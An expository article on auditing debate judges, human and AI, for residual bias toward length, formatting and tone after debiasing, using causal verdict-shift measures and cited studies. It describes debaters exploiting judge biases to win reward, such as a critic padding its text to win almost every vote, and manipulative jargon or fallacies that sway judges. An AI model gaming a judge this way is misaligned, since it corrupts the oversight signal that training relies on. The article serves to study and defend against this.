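# Auditing Debate Judges for Residual Sensitivity to Presentation

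## Debate judges and the reason to audit them after debiasing

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winning side. The judge may be a person or another AI model, usually a weaker one. Developers can then train the debaters on the verdicts, so if the judge leans towards the longer or more polished case, training rewards length and polish. Developers therefore try to debias the judge so that presentation does not affect the verdict. An audit for residual sensitivity measures how much of the effect remains afterwards. The auditor holds the arguments fixed, changes how one side presents them, and records how far the verdicts move.

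*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game. Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads everything and names a winner. The rules let both debaters give the same answer, although many later experiments assign them opposite ones. After training, a user can take a debater's opening answer and skip the debate.

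The judge has to choose well despite knowing less than the debaters. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports now has the fact that decides the choice. Such exchanges favour the truth only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues called this their central claim and treated it as an empirical question.

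Their experiment tested the claim on images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Pixels can't be padded or given a tone, so the result left open what happens when debaters argue in sentences. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed as an open question whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

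### Where the evidence on debate stands

By late 2026, the results on debate were encouraging for human judges and mixed for AI judges. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, argued both sides, with three turns of at most 100 words per side. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards, so the researchers could separate the debate's effect from the judges' prior beliefs. For comparison, some judges instead took part in a "consultancy", in which they questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements.

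The human experiments had 507 participants across five conditions. The AI judges below received no instructions about what to believe beforehand. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the procedure had no effect.

| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| People, consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
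| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.85% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

People gained about 16 points but still answered fewer than six in ten questions correctly, with only two options to choose from. The paper's title is more definite than its results for AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant at the usual .05 level. Only Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, clearly failed, and its performance fell sharply. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so a debate could add little. That fits the earlier work they review, in which debate helped most when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge.

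The study provides little evidence about how style affects judges, because the debaters had no training against these judges and the researchers did not vary an argument's presentation while keeping its substance the same. A judge whose accuracy rises after a debate may have followed the evidence throughout, or may sometimes have been swayed by fluent prose but followed the evidence often enough to improve overall.

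### Who judges, and how a verdict becomes a reward

A human judge reads the transcript and applies an instruction such as "choose the side that gave the most true and useful information". A prompted language model can follow the same kind of instruction and judge thousands of debates in the time a person needs for a few. A third kind of judge is a reward model, which developers train to predict verdicts collected from people. Irving and colleagues proposed this because human time is expensive, and suggested checking the predictor by showing the same debate to it and to a person. This check can miss sensitivity to presentation, because if the people who supplied the verdicts favoured confident prose, an accurate predictor will favour it too, and the two will agree.

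*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to solve mathematics problems and a critic to argue that the solutions are wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is prompted to judge each debate and votes eight times. The generator's reward is the share of votes it wins, and the critic receives the rest, so a six-to-two vote for the generator gives it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training then makes both debaters more likely to write whatever earned a higher reward.

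That sum does not distinguish a vote for a sound objection from a vote for a long one. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic's texts grew substantially longer and the critic won on almost every problem, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to the judge's bias towards verbosity. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge remained reliable, and debate training did better than training the generator against the judge alone. A bias towards style matters more in a debate judge than in a one-off evaluator, because a debater in training has thousands of attempts to find it.

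Human judges have this weakness too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to name the culprit in debates about detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style of argument, such as needless jargon or extra length. Verdicts moved towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure does not isolate the effect of presentation, because the long version added a supporting reason, another version contained deliberate fallacies, and Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already moved at least one of six AI judges. It is still evidence that an opponent's chance to reply does not cancel the effect.

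### An invented example: the bridge inspection

Suppose that two debaters dispute whether an inspection report shows that a bridge must close. Debater A says that it must, and Debater B says that it may stay open. The judge has not read the report and has to decide which answer it supports. The bridge, the report and both debaters are invented. One of A's arguments, in plain form, is:

> The report records a 4 mm crack in the north girder.

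Padded, the same argument might run:

> The report records a 4 mm crack in the north girder.

More formally:

> The inspection report documents the presence of a crack, measuring 4 mm, in the north girder.

And as a bulleted list:

> - Source: the inspection report
> - Finding: a 4 mm crack
> - Location: the north girder

All four versions describe the same crack, of the same size, in the same girder. Padding may not always leave the content unchanged, since extra words can obscure a point or suggest a new one. If a judge votes eight times on each version, and the plain one wins six votes while the bulleted one wins seven, A's reward rises from 0.75 to 0.875 even though the judge has learned nothing more about the bridge. A single extra vote could easily be chance, but if the gain recurs over many debates, training will push A towards using bullets whether or not the bridge is safe.

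### Three kinds of debiasing

**Instructing the judge.** The developer tells the judge to ignore length, tone and formatting, or gives it a procedure that directs its attention elsewhere, such as a scoring rubric or a requirement to reason step by step before deciding. This takes little effort and works for people as well as models. Irving and colleagues listed better instructions among the remedies for judges who believe what they want to hear.

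A developer can train the judge to be less sensitive to presentation, for example by showing it pairs of texts that differ only in presentation and rewarding the same verdict on both. *FairJudge* (2026) addresses the influence of answer position, length and formatting on AI judges. Its training method includes a reward for consistency between scoring answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs. Human judges can also practise, but nobody can update them the way a developer updates a model.

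**Rewriting the transcript** means having a separate program or model restate both sides in one uniform style before the judge sees them. Ideally, this would turn all four versions of A's argument in the bridge debate into the same sentence. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) recommends normalising formatting before judging or telling the judge to disregard it, but neither measure was among the nine strategies the paper compared.

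### Why better accuracy does not settle the matter

Testing a debiased judge on debates with known answers is useful, but a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the judge has become less sensitive to presentation. For example, a hypothetical judge picks the correct side in 80% of debates when that side has the bulleted text and in 60% when the opponent has it. If the two situations are equally common, its accuracy is 70%. A new rubric makes the judge read more carefully, and the figures rise to 90% and 70%. Accuracy is now 80%, but the gap between the two situations is still 20 percentage points.

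The test set can also hide a judge's bias. If the correct side happens to write more tidily in the available debates, a judge who favors tidy writing will score well because of the bias, and removing it could lower the score. The bias stops helping once a debater on the wrong side learns to write tidily too.

Soumik found that debiasing can bring a judge closer to human preferences without making it less sensitive to formatting. One strategy combined a five-part rubric with step-by-step reasoning and ran the judge twice, with the order of the two answers reversed. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% on 400 comparisons of chatbot answers. Soumik measured formatting bias separately, on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (the simple markup that produces headings, bold type and bullets). The score is the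 share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so a judge with no preference scores zero. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 before the strategy was applied and 0.73 after.

A rise of 0.05 on a test of this size may be noise, so it is safest to conclude only that the pull toward markdown did not shrink. When Soumik asked the same model only to reason step by step, agreement reached 65.2%, lower than under the combined strategy, but the markdown score fell to 0.49. A developer choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the combined strategy, which left more of the formatting bias in place. The preference also does not look like a fair response to readability, because two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. These tests compared single answers, without an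 opponent to object, so the results may not carry over to debates.

Training a judge does not guarantee that it is free of bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports susceptibility to twelve biases separately from accuracy on unaltered data, and finds that strong judges remain highly susceptible to several of them. These judges include Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model. A judge trained to disregard bullets may still be swayed by padding or a formal tone.

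Rewriting hides the original bullets from the judge, but differences in presentation can still get through because the rewriter works from those bullets. It might keep the padded version of the crack argument longer than the plain one, or turn the formal version into a more confident sentence, and the judge would then react to that difference. An auditor who alters the transcript after rewriting would miss this. The altered argument has to enter where a debater's own words would, so that the test covers the rewriter and the judge together.

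## What residual sensitivity is: the shift in verdict caused by presentation

If the judge in the bridge debate picks A in 60% of runs when A's text is plain and in 70% when it is bulleted, with everything else unchanged, the bullets have moved the verdict by 10 percentage points. The verdict shift is the average of these differences over many debates. Residual sensitivity is a judge's verdict shift after debiasing.

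The definition compares two potential outcomes, the statistician's term for what would happen to the same case with and without a treatment. Here the case is a debate and the treatment is a perturbation. Write P(a, b) for the chance that A wins when A submits text a and B submits text b, and mark a perturbed text with a prime. Perturbing A's text changes A's chance of winning by

> shift for A = P(a′, b) − P(a, b)

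and perturbing B's text changes B's chance by

> shift for B = P(a, b) − P(a, b′)

The order is reversed in the second line because the judge must pick a winner, so every point that A loses goes to B.

"Everything else" covers the question, the speaking order, the judge's instructions and the opponent's replies. In a live debate, B might respond to a jargon-laden argument by complaining about the jargon. The auditor keeps B's text the same so that only the change in presentation can cause a difference in the verdict. The verdict shift therefore leaves out the effect of anything an opponent could do to counter the style.

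Adding the two lines gives P(a′, b) − P(a, b′), because the term for the two plain texts cancels. An auditor can therefore perturb A in one copy of each debate and B in the other, subtract, and halve the result. This saves a third of the runs and removes any advantage that A has for other reasons, such as speaking first. However, the auditor learns only the average of the two shifts, so a style that gives A 8 points and B nothing looks the same as one that gives each side 4.

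Most researchers who study the effects of wording can't observe how the same reader would respond to two versions of a text. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) ask, among other things, whether an angrier version of an online post would have changed how readers judged its author. A language model can write the angrier version, but no reader ever responded to it, so they have to predict the response. An auditor can show an AI judge both versions in separate sessions. A human judge would remember the first version, so the auditor has to give the two versions to different groups of people and compare the averages.

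### Why past debates give the wrong number

Checking whether bulleted arguments win more often in a thousand existing debates would mix the effect of style with that of argument quality, although it would take less work. Suppose that strong cases win 70% of the time and weak ones 30%, whatever their formatting. Suppose also that debaters with strong cases like bullets, so that three quarters of the bulleted texts are strong but only a quarter of the plain ones are. Bulleted texts then win 60% of the time and plain texts 40%, a 20-point gap even though the verdict shift is zero.

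In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) produced this error on purpose. They took film reviews, added typos only to those that began with a vowel, and had a reward model score them all. There was no reason for the first letter to affect the scores. Yet the two groups' average scores suggested that starting with a vowel lowered a review's score, and this apparent effect grew as the researchers added more typos. When they instead estimated the effect by rewriting each review and correcting for the rewriter's side effects, it stayed near zero.

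Reber and colleagues then applied both methods to several leading reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than the rewriting method did, and they conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of how people measure it. For sentiment, the simple comparison erred in the other direction and gave a smaller effect than rewriting. These models were scoring single texts, so the result does not show that debate judges are free of length bias, but it is a good reason to distrust any measure of bias that comes from unaltered transcripts.

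Other researchers have used experiments for the same reason. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an association between the wording of a scoring rubric and an AI judge's decisions, but notes that differences in difficulty between the items could explain it, so it uses paired tests that change one thing at a time. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining several AI judges, measures how their scores respond to controlled changes. Earlier methods relied on statistics such as how often the judges agree. Agreement would be little help against a shared bias, because judges that all give higher scores to bulleted answers will agree with each other.

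The best-known correction for style is an older, correlational one. AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which a GPT-4 model compares each chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with the answers of a baseline model. Long answers did suspiciously well. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length, and estimated it from the existing comparisons with a regression:

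> chance of winning = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term represents how good the chatbot is, and the instruction term represents how hard the task is. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers, but each extra word adds less than the one before. After fitting all three terms, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

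The correction worked well as a repair to a leaderboard. Before the correction, the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The correction narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. It also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98.

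An auditor of debate judges should still not rely on this regression. The length term picks up whatever tends to come with length in the data, including extra facts that should help an answer win. Dubois and colleagues also had to stop developers from exploiting the term by shortening their model's answers to questions it handles badly. The bad answers would then all be short, so the regression would attribute their poor quality to length and the corrected score would go up. They added a mild penalty on the length term so that the regression would attribute poor answers to the model first.

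The regression also needs some long and some short answers from every model, a condition statisticians call positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for positivity, and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers where the condition fails. Similarly, if a debater always uses bullets, no analysis of its past debates can separate the effect of the bullets from the effect of the debater, so the auditor has to write a version without bullets.

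### Two hundred debates, each judged twice

In a hypothetical audit, the auditor takes 200 debates and makes two copies of each, one with A's text in bullets and one with B's. The judge reads each copy once. A wins 118 debates when A has the bullets and 102 when B has them.

| | A wins when B has the bullets | B wins when B has the bullets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins when A has the bullets | 92 | 26 | 118 |
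| B wins when A has the bullets | 10 | 72 | 82 |
| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

In 164 debates, the same debater wins both times. The verdict moves toward the perturbed side in 26 debates, where whoever has the bullets wins, and away from it in 10, where whoever has the bullets loses.

A's wins differ by 16 out of 200, or 8 percentage points. Between the copies, A gained bullets and B lost them, so the verdict shift per perturbation is half of that, or 4 points. Equivalently, the side with the bullets won 118 + 98 = 216 of the 400 verdicts, or 54%, which is 4 points more than the 50% it would have won if bullets had no effect.

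Published audits often report the difference without halving it, so figures from different papers need converting before they can be compared. Soumik's markdown score of 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, for example, is a shift of 34 points on the scale used here.

The flip rate is 36 out of 200, or 18%. It counts every changed verdict in either direction, including changes unrelated to bullets. A judge who tossed a coin would, on average, flip on half of all pairs and have a verdict shift of zero. Many AI judges give different answers to the same text on different runs, so an auditor needs the repeat baseline to interpret the 18%. Random flips affect the verdict shift less because they tend to fall equally in both directions and cancel, but it takes a statistical test to assess whether the split of 26 to 10 could be luck.

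The shift's effect on accuracy depends on which debater uses the style. Suppose the judge picks the correct side in 70% of plain debates, and bullets raise either debater's chance of winning by 4 percentage points. Accuracy falls to 66% if only wrong debaters use bullets and rises to 74% if only correct debaters do. If exactly one side uses them and it is equally likely to be either, accuracy averages 70%. Training can upset this balance. If the wrong debater is the one using bullets in three cases out of four, accuracy drops to 68% with no change in the judge.

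A won 220 of the 400 verdicts in the table, or 55%. Bullets can't explain this lead, since each side had them equally often. Perhaps A spoke first and the judge favours first speakers, or perhaps A had the better case more often. To find out, the auditor would have to rerun the debates with the speaking order reversed. The 4-point shift doesn't depend on the answer, because A's lead is present in both copies, whatever its cause.

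Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If bullets raise verdicts by an average of 10 points in 100 debates about engineering and lower them by an average of 10 points in 100 debates about ethics, the verdict shift over all 200 is zero. A debater who noticed the pattern could use bullets only for engineering and gain an average of 10 points in those debates, or 5 points over the whole set. An auditor who suspects such a split should choose the groups beforehand and report a shift for each one.

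The measured shift also depends on which texts the auditor starts from. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect of an attribute on texts that already have it from its effect on texts that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially. Writers tend to use bullets where the material suits them, so removing bullets from those passages may hurt more than adding them elsewhere would help. An auditor who wants to know how much a debater could gain by adopting a new style needs the effect of adding that style to texts that lacked it.

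### Auditing the judge, the rewriter, or both

When debiasing includes a rewriting step, there are two places to make the perturbation, and they yield different quantities. Let N(a) stand for the rewriter's version of A's text. An auditor who adds bullets after the rewriting measures the judge alone:

> judge alone = P(N(a)′, N(b)) − P(N(a), N(b))

An auditor who adds them before the rewriting measures the whole pipeline:

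> pipeline = P(N(a′), N(b)) − P(N(a), N(b))

The figures for the judge alone and for the whole pipeline can differ in either direction. A judge's 10-point bias toward bullets does no harm if the pipeline's rewriter removes every bullet. But a judge unaffected by bullets may still react to some other difference the rewriter creates when it converts them. The pipeline figure measures what a debater stands to gain from presentation. The figure for the judge alone still helps locate problems and shows what would happen if the rewriter let something through.

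Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, compared instructions and rewriting on one kind of presentation, the appearance of being well sourced. They wrote pairs of answers with the same content and added source labels, citation markers or blocks of evidence to one answer in each pair. The judge could choose either answer or declare a tie. On pairs built from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, judges were simply told to pick the better answer. GPT-5.5 chose the one with the additions 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

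The last two figures do not necessarily show indifference, because where ties are possible, the plain answer may have won far less than the other half. Zhao and colleagues therefore subtract the plain answer's wins from the decorated answer's. Half that difference is on the same scale as the verdict shift if each tie counts as half a win for each side. They also tested each part of the decoration separately. Extra length did not account for the preference, while source labels alone produced one of the strongest effects. A correlation between citations and winning could not have separated the effect of labels from that of length.

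The instruction test has the structure needed to support a claim about residual sensitivity. The same judges compared the same pairs of answers under five instructions, ranging from a plain request for a preference to a rule that required a tie when the content was equivalent. In one set of 100 pairs, the decorated answer was slightly more generic than the plain one, but the difference was so small that both human annotators preferred the plain answer in only one pair. GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer in 50.5% of comparisons under the weakest instruction and in none under the strict ones, a drop that can be attributed to the instruction because nothing else changed.

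A zero of this kind doesn't prove that the judge is insensitive to presentation. A judge that began penalizing citations and always picked the plain answer would also give the decorated one no wins, but its verdict shift would be large and negative. The strict instructions also led the judges to call ties between answers that differed in quality. Zhao and colleagues' rewriting method largely avoided this problem. One model call removes the citation styling and keeps the answer and its reasoning, and a second call judges the result. The test feeds in the decorated answers before the first call, so it covers both calls.

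"Residual" implies a comparison with the judge's sensitivity before debiasing. If an audit finds a 4-point shift after debiasing, the shift may have been 10 points or 4 before, and the debiasing achieved something only in the first case. The auditor should therefore test the judge before and after debiasing on the same debates with the same perturbed texts. If the debates changed between audits, the comparison would have the same problem as the leaderboards, because a difference in the debates could be mistaken for an improvement in the judge.

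Reber and colleagues give an example of how correlational measurements can make a before-and-after comparison misleading. They tested a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including one towards length, from an earlier model. When they compared average scores, the new model looked much less biased. When they used the rewriting method, the improvement on length was smaller, and there were signs that the new model might now be penalising complex texts.

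Debiasing can also shrink the percentage-point shift by making the judge more certain of its verdicts in general, even if its bias toward bullets is unchanged. A judge that already gives A a 98% chance can move only 2 points further in A's favour. Reporting how lopsided the unperturbed verdicts were before and after debiasing lets a reader check for this.

### The Brown University study of human judges

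Liu and colleagues at Brown University measured a verdict shift in human participants using actual debates. For each of four detective stories with known solutions, they had language models argue over two suspects, the culprit and an innocent person. In each six-turn debate, both sides recounted the facts, then made their accusations, then answered each other. The participants never saw the original stories.

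Every story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, for 68 debates in all. The four manipulations were unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, and anchoring, in which a debater keeps returning to one early fact as the standard for everything else. The researchers applied each manipulation to the side accusing the culprit in two debates per story and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in two others, so the right and wrong sides were manipulated equally often. Only the manipulated side's accusation and rebuttal changed.

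Each of the 369 participants judged a single debate, so the study has no flip rate. It estimates the verdict shift by comparing groups, with a logistic regression on one variable, X. This is +1 if side A has the manipulation, −1 if side B has it, and 0 in an ordinary debate:

> log-odds of choosing A = α + βX

The intercept α measures how popular side A is regardless of the manipulation, and β measures how far the manipulation pulls the verdict toward the side using it. To express this pull in percentage points, Liu and colleagues take A's chance of winning when A uses the manipulation, subtract its chance when B uses it, and halve the difference, as in the table of 200 debates. The fitted chances were 69.3% when A used it and 52.0% when B did, which gives the overall shift of 8.6 points.

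The raw results don't fit the model exactly. Participants chose A in 66.9% of cases when A had the manipulation and in 49.7% when B had it, and half of that gap is again 8.6 points. But in the ordinary debates they chose A 70.8% of the time, where the model predicts 61.0%. Taken at face value, manipulating A's text lowered A's share by about 4 points, and manipulating B's text raised B's share by about 21. Only 72 people judged ordinary debates, though, so the 70.8% could easily be off by 10 points, and the manipulations may have helped both sides. The average of 8.6 points is better supported than any claim that the effect was equal for the two sides.

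None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect of its own.

| Manipulation | Shift toward its user (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

About 75 people judged each kind, too few to detect shifts of this size reliably. The study also found no evidence that the four kinds differ from one another. These results therefore don't establish that length is the most dangerous kind or that jargon is safe.

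Speaking order seemed to matter more than style. Participants named the culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of order, but the design can't establish that, because the correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The gap could instead reflect which stories were harder to judge from a debate. Readers of the full text on the website that published the mysteries had identified the culprits about as readily in both pairs, which is some evidence against that explanation. The 8.6-point shift doesn't have this problem, because both sides received the manipulations equally often in every story.

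After giving their verdicts, participants said which side had seemed more biased. Of the 297 who had read a manipulated debate, 88 correctly named the more biased side, and 47.7% of them had voted for it, compared with 63.2% of the others. This difference doesn't establish that spotting a manipulation protects people from it, because it is a correlation of the kind that the experiment otherwise avoids. People who had just voted against a side may have been readier to call it biased. Those who named the correct side were also no better at finding the culprit (52.3% against 51.2%). And 48.6% of the people who read an ordinary debate reported noticing bias in it, not far below the 55.2% for manipulated debates.

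Liu and colleagues preregistered their plan and list their departures from it. They added a limit on reading speed, which accounts for 29 of the 31 people they excluded, and they switched from odds ratios to percentage points. They also dropped a planned comparison between human and AI judges.

The researchers deliberately selected manipulations that worked, which is the most important departure from everyday conditions. Six AI judges screened each manipulated debate, and the researchers regenerated it until at least one judge moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6-point figure therefore applies to manipulations that had already worked on at least one judge. If one rewrite in three moved readers by 9 points and the rest did nothing, the average over all rewrites would be 3 points, but a perfect screen would leave only the rewrites worth 9. The real screen was far from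 perfect, since each model gave a single verdict on each debate and a chance change in one verdict could let a debate through. Even so, the figure does not measure the effect of ordinary differences in style between debaters.

A screened sample may be more relevant to a developer worried about training, because a debater in training also keeps what wins and discards the rest. The match is loose, since Liu and colleagues screened for effects on AI models and then measured effects on people, whereas a debater trained on human verdicts would select for effects on people directly, over many more attempts. The participants had also received no debiasing beyond a practice debate with feedback on how to weigh the evidence. Their 8.6 points is therefore a baseline, and someone could test a checklist or better instructions against it by running the same debates with new participants.

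## Which changes of presentation leave the content unchanged

A change in verdict counts as sensitivity to presentation only if the edit left the content unchanged. The long and fallacious versions that Liu and colleagues tested do not meet this condition, because they also changed the arguments. Smaller edits can also change an argument, so the auditor needs a rule for deciding whether A's argument is still the same after a rewrite replaces "crack" with "discontinuity" or drops "probably".

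### Three meanings of "same content"

"Same content" could mean that two versions of an argument assert the same propositions, that they are equally strong evidence for the debater's answer, or that the same verdict is correct for both. These tests usually give the same result. Putting A's sentence about the crack into bullets passes all of them, and deleting the sentence fails all of them if it is A's only argument.

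They disagree when A adds something irrelevant, such as the fact that the inspector came on a Tuesday. A has then asserted a new proposition without strengthening the case for closing the bridge. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) uses additions like this to test whether language models give consistent answers. In one example, the sentence "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" is added before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, which leaves the correct answer unchanged.

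The strength of the evidence can also change while the propositions stay the same. Suppose A has a record of sounding certain only when it is right. If A repeats the claim about the crack in a more certain tone, it asserts nothing new about the bridge, but the judge has more reason to believe the claim. But stronger evidence does not always change the correct verdict. If the rules require closing any bridge with a crack of more than 3 mm, a further remark about rust strengthens A's case but does not change who should win, because the crack is already 4 mm.

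Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, classify edits by the correct verdict. This is the most practical of the tests for an auditor. Careful readers may agree that A should win and still disagree about how strong A's evidence is, or about whether "records" and "documents" express the same proposition. Write y*(x, c) for the verdict that is correct for a text x under a criterion c, and T for a type of edit. The edit is content-neutral if

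> y*(Tx, c) = y*(x, c) for every text x in the domain of interest

The condition has to hold for every text, or the definition would be too broad. Adding the remark about rust changes nothing in a debate that the crack has already settled, but it could change the outcome of a closer one, so adding a reason is not a content-neutral type of edit. Using bullets should not change the outcome of even the closest debate. The requirement matters because the verdict shift is a change in probability, and an extra reason could properly raise A's chance of winning from 70% to 80% even if A was already the likely winner.

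The correct verdict is the one that a careful reader should reach from the transcript, given whatever else the judge knows. If "correct" meant only that the judge had picked the true answer, nothing a debater wrote could change the correct verdict, because the bridge is safe or unsafe whatever anyone says about it. Even a forged measurement would then be content-neutral. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with an equivalent criterion for scientific sentences, asking whether a sentence claims more than the evidence supports.

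### What the definition implies for an auditor

Whether a perturbation is neutral depends on the judge's criterion. A formal rewrite of A's speech does not change which answer the arguments support, but it may matter a great deal to a judge of public speaking. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares language models with people as raters of debate speeches, and names rhetorical style as one aspect of quality that models might rate separately in future. Under that criterion, a livelier version of a speech can deserve a higher score. Even the instruction to choose the side with the most "true and useful information" is ambiguous, because a reader might reasonably find a well-organised argument more useful.

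Audits of debiasing by instruction are harder to interpret when the instruction also changes the judging criterion. Suppose a developer first asks the judge to pick the more persuasive case, and later asks it to decide which answer the arguments support and to ignore tone. A warmer tone may deserve to win under the first instruction but not the second. If tone then changes the verdicts less, part of that drop reflects the change of task. The auditor can avoid this by using the same criterion both times and adding only the request to ignore tone.

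The number of words an edit changes is a poor guide to whether it leaves the content unchanged. Adding one digit turns "a 4 mm crack" into "a 14 mm crack", while rewriting a whole speech in a formal style may leave every claim as it was. Chen and colleagues make the same point about scientific sentences, where changing "some" to "all" can turn a supported claim into an unsupported one.

An auditor can't always tell whether an edit changes the content by comparing the two texts. Replacing "the north girder" with "the main girder" leaves the content unchanged if the bridge has one main girder and it is the north one, which someone has to check in the inspection report. Otherwise, the edit may change the crack's location to a part that matters more.

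### What three annotators made of the edits

Chen and colleagues had people check their edits. A language model produced 478 pairs, each containing a scientific sentence and an edited version. The edit was meant to make the sentence claim more in 288 pairs and to change only the surface in the other 190. A model from a different family checked the facts, wording and length. Three annotators then read every pair alongside the evidence, without knowing which sentence was the edit or what kind of edit it was. They decided which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, and had to quote the words responsible.

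Before collecting the data, Chen and colleagues set a minimum level of agreement between annotators: 75% of items, averaged over the three pairs. They excluded any type of edit that fell short, reasoning that if people can't agree whether an edit changes a claim, a judge's response to it has no clear interpretation.

| Edit meant to leave the claim unchanged | Items | Agreement | Items that a majority read as unchanged |
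|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 20 | 1.000 | 20 |
| Formal register | 55 | 0.976 | 54 |
| Reordering of clauses | 23 | 0.971 | 22 |
| Padding | 59 | 0.689 | excluded |
| Elaboration | 33 | 0.404 | excluded |

The annotators evidently read the pairs rather than reaching perfect agreement by answering "neither" to everything. The two kinds of pair were mixed together, and a majority identified the intended overstatement in 246 of the 288 strengthened sentences. The formatting sample is small, though. Even if one format change in seven altered the claim, a sample of 20 would contain no such case about 5% of the time.

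The items were also single sentences, and reformatting a longer passage can change its meaning in more ways. If A writes, "The bridge must close unless the crack is stable," a careless conversion to bullets might put closing on one line and stability on another, and lose the "unless" that connected them. The auditor should keep such linking words and avoid putting one favourable fact in bold, because that would add emphasis as well as structure.

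Changing the word order can also change the content. "In the north girder, the report records a 4 mm crack" makes the same claim as "the report records a 4 mm crack in the north girder". But "although the crack is small, it is growing" emphasizes the growth, while "although the crack is growing, it is small" emphasizes the size. In a formal rewrite, the verb is the word most likely to alter the meaning. "The report documents a crack" is a fair substitute for "the report records a crack", but "the report confirms a crack" implies that someone had already suspected it.

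### Padding and elaboration

Padding did badly partly because the writing model lengthened sentences with phrases such as "as is often observed", "in practice" and "as is well known", which look like filler but each add a claim that was not in the evidence. In the bridge debate, "As is well known, the north girder has a 4 mm crack" would present the crack's existence as generally accepted, giving A a considerable advantage if B disputes it.

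A majority of annotators judged that 31 of the first 46 padded or elaborated items (67.4%) claimed more in one version than in the other. Chen and colleagues revised the writing model's instructions three times without solving the problem. They then had a program search each sentence for a fixed list of phrases and reject any pair in which the listed phrases differed. In a new batch of 46 items produced under this filter, the same annotators judged only 5 (10.9%) to be changed.

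However, agreement between the annotators did not improve. It was 0.601 in the first batch and 0.572 in the second, because the annotators now disagreed about something else. Many of the remaining edits added a short description of something the sentence already mentioned, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". One annotator marked 32 of the 46 new items as changing the claim, and the other two almost never did. That annotator had agreed well with the others on the main set of items, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The annotators' guide had no rule for such descriptions. Chen and colleagues have since added a rule that they leave the claim unchanged, but did not apply it to the existing labels.

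The low figures for padding and elaboration in the table appear to combine the two batches, since the item counts add up to 92 and the weighted average agreement matches. They therefore understate how well people might agree on padding that has passed the filter. What such padding would look like is fairly clear, because Chen and colleagues' definition allows only longer grammar, such as spelling out an abbreviation or turning a verb into a noun. A's argument could become:

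> The report contains a record of a crack, which measures 4 millimetres, in the girder on the north side.

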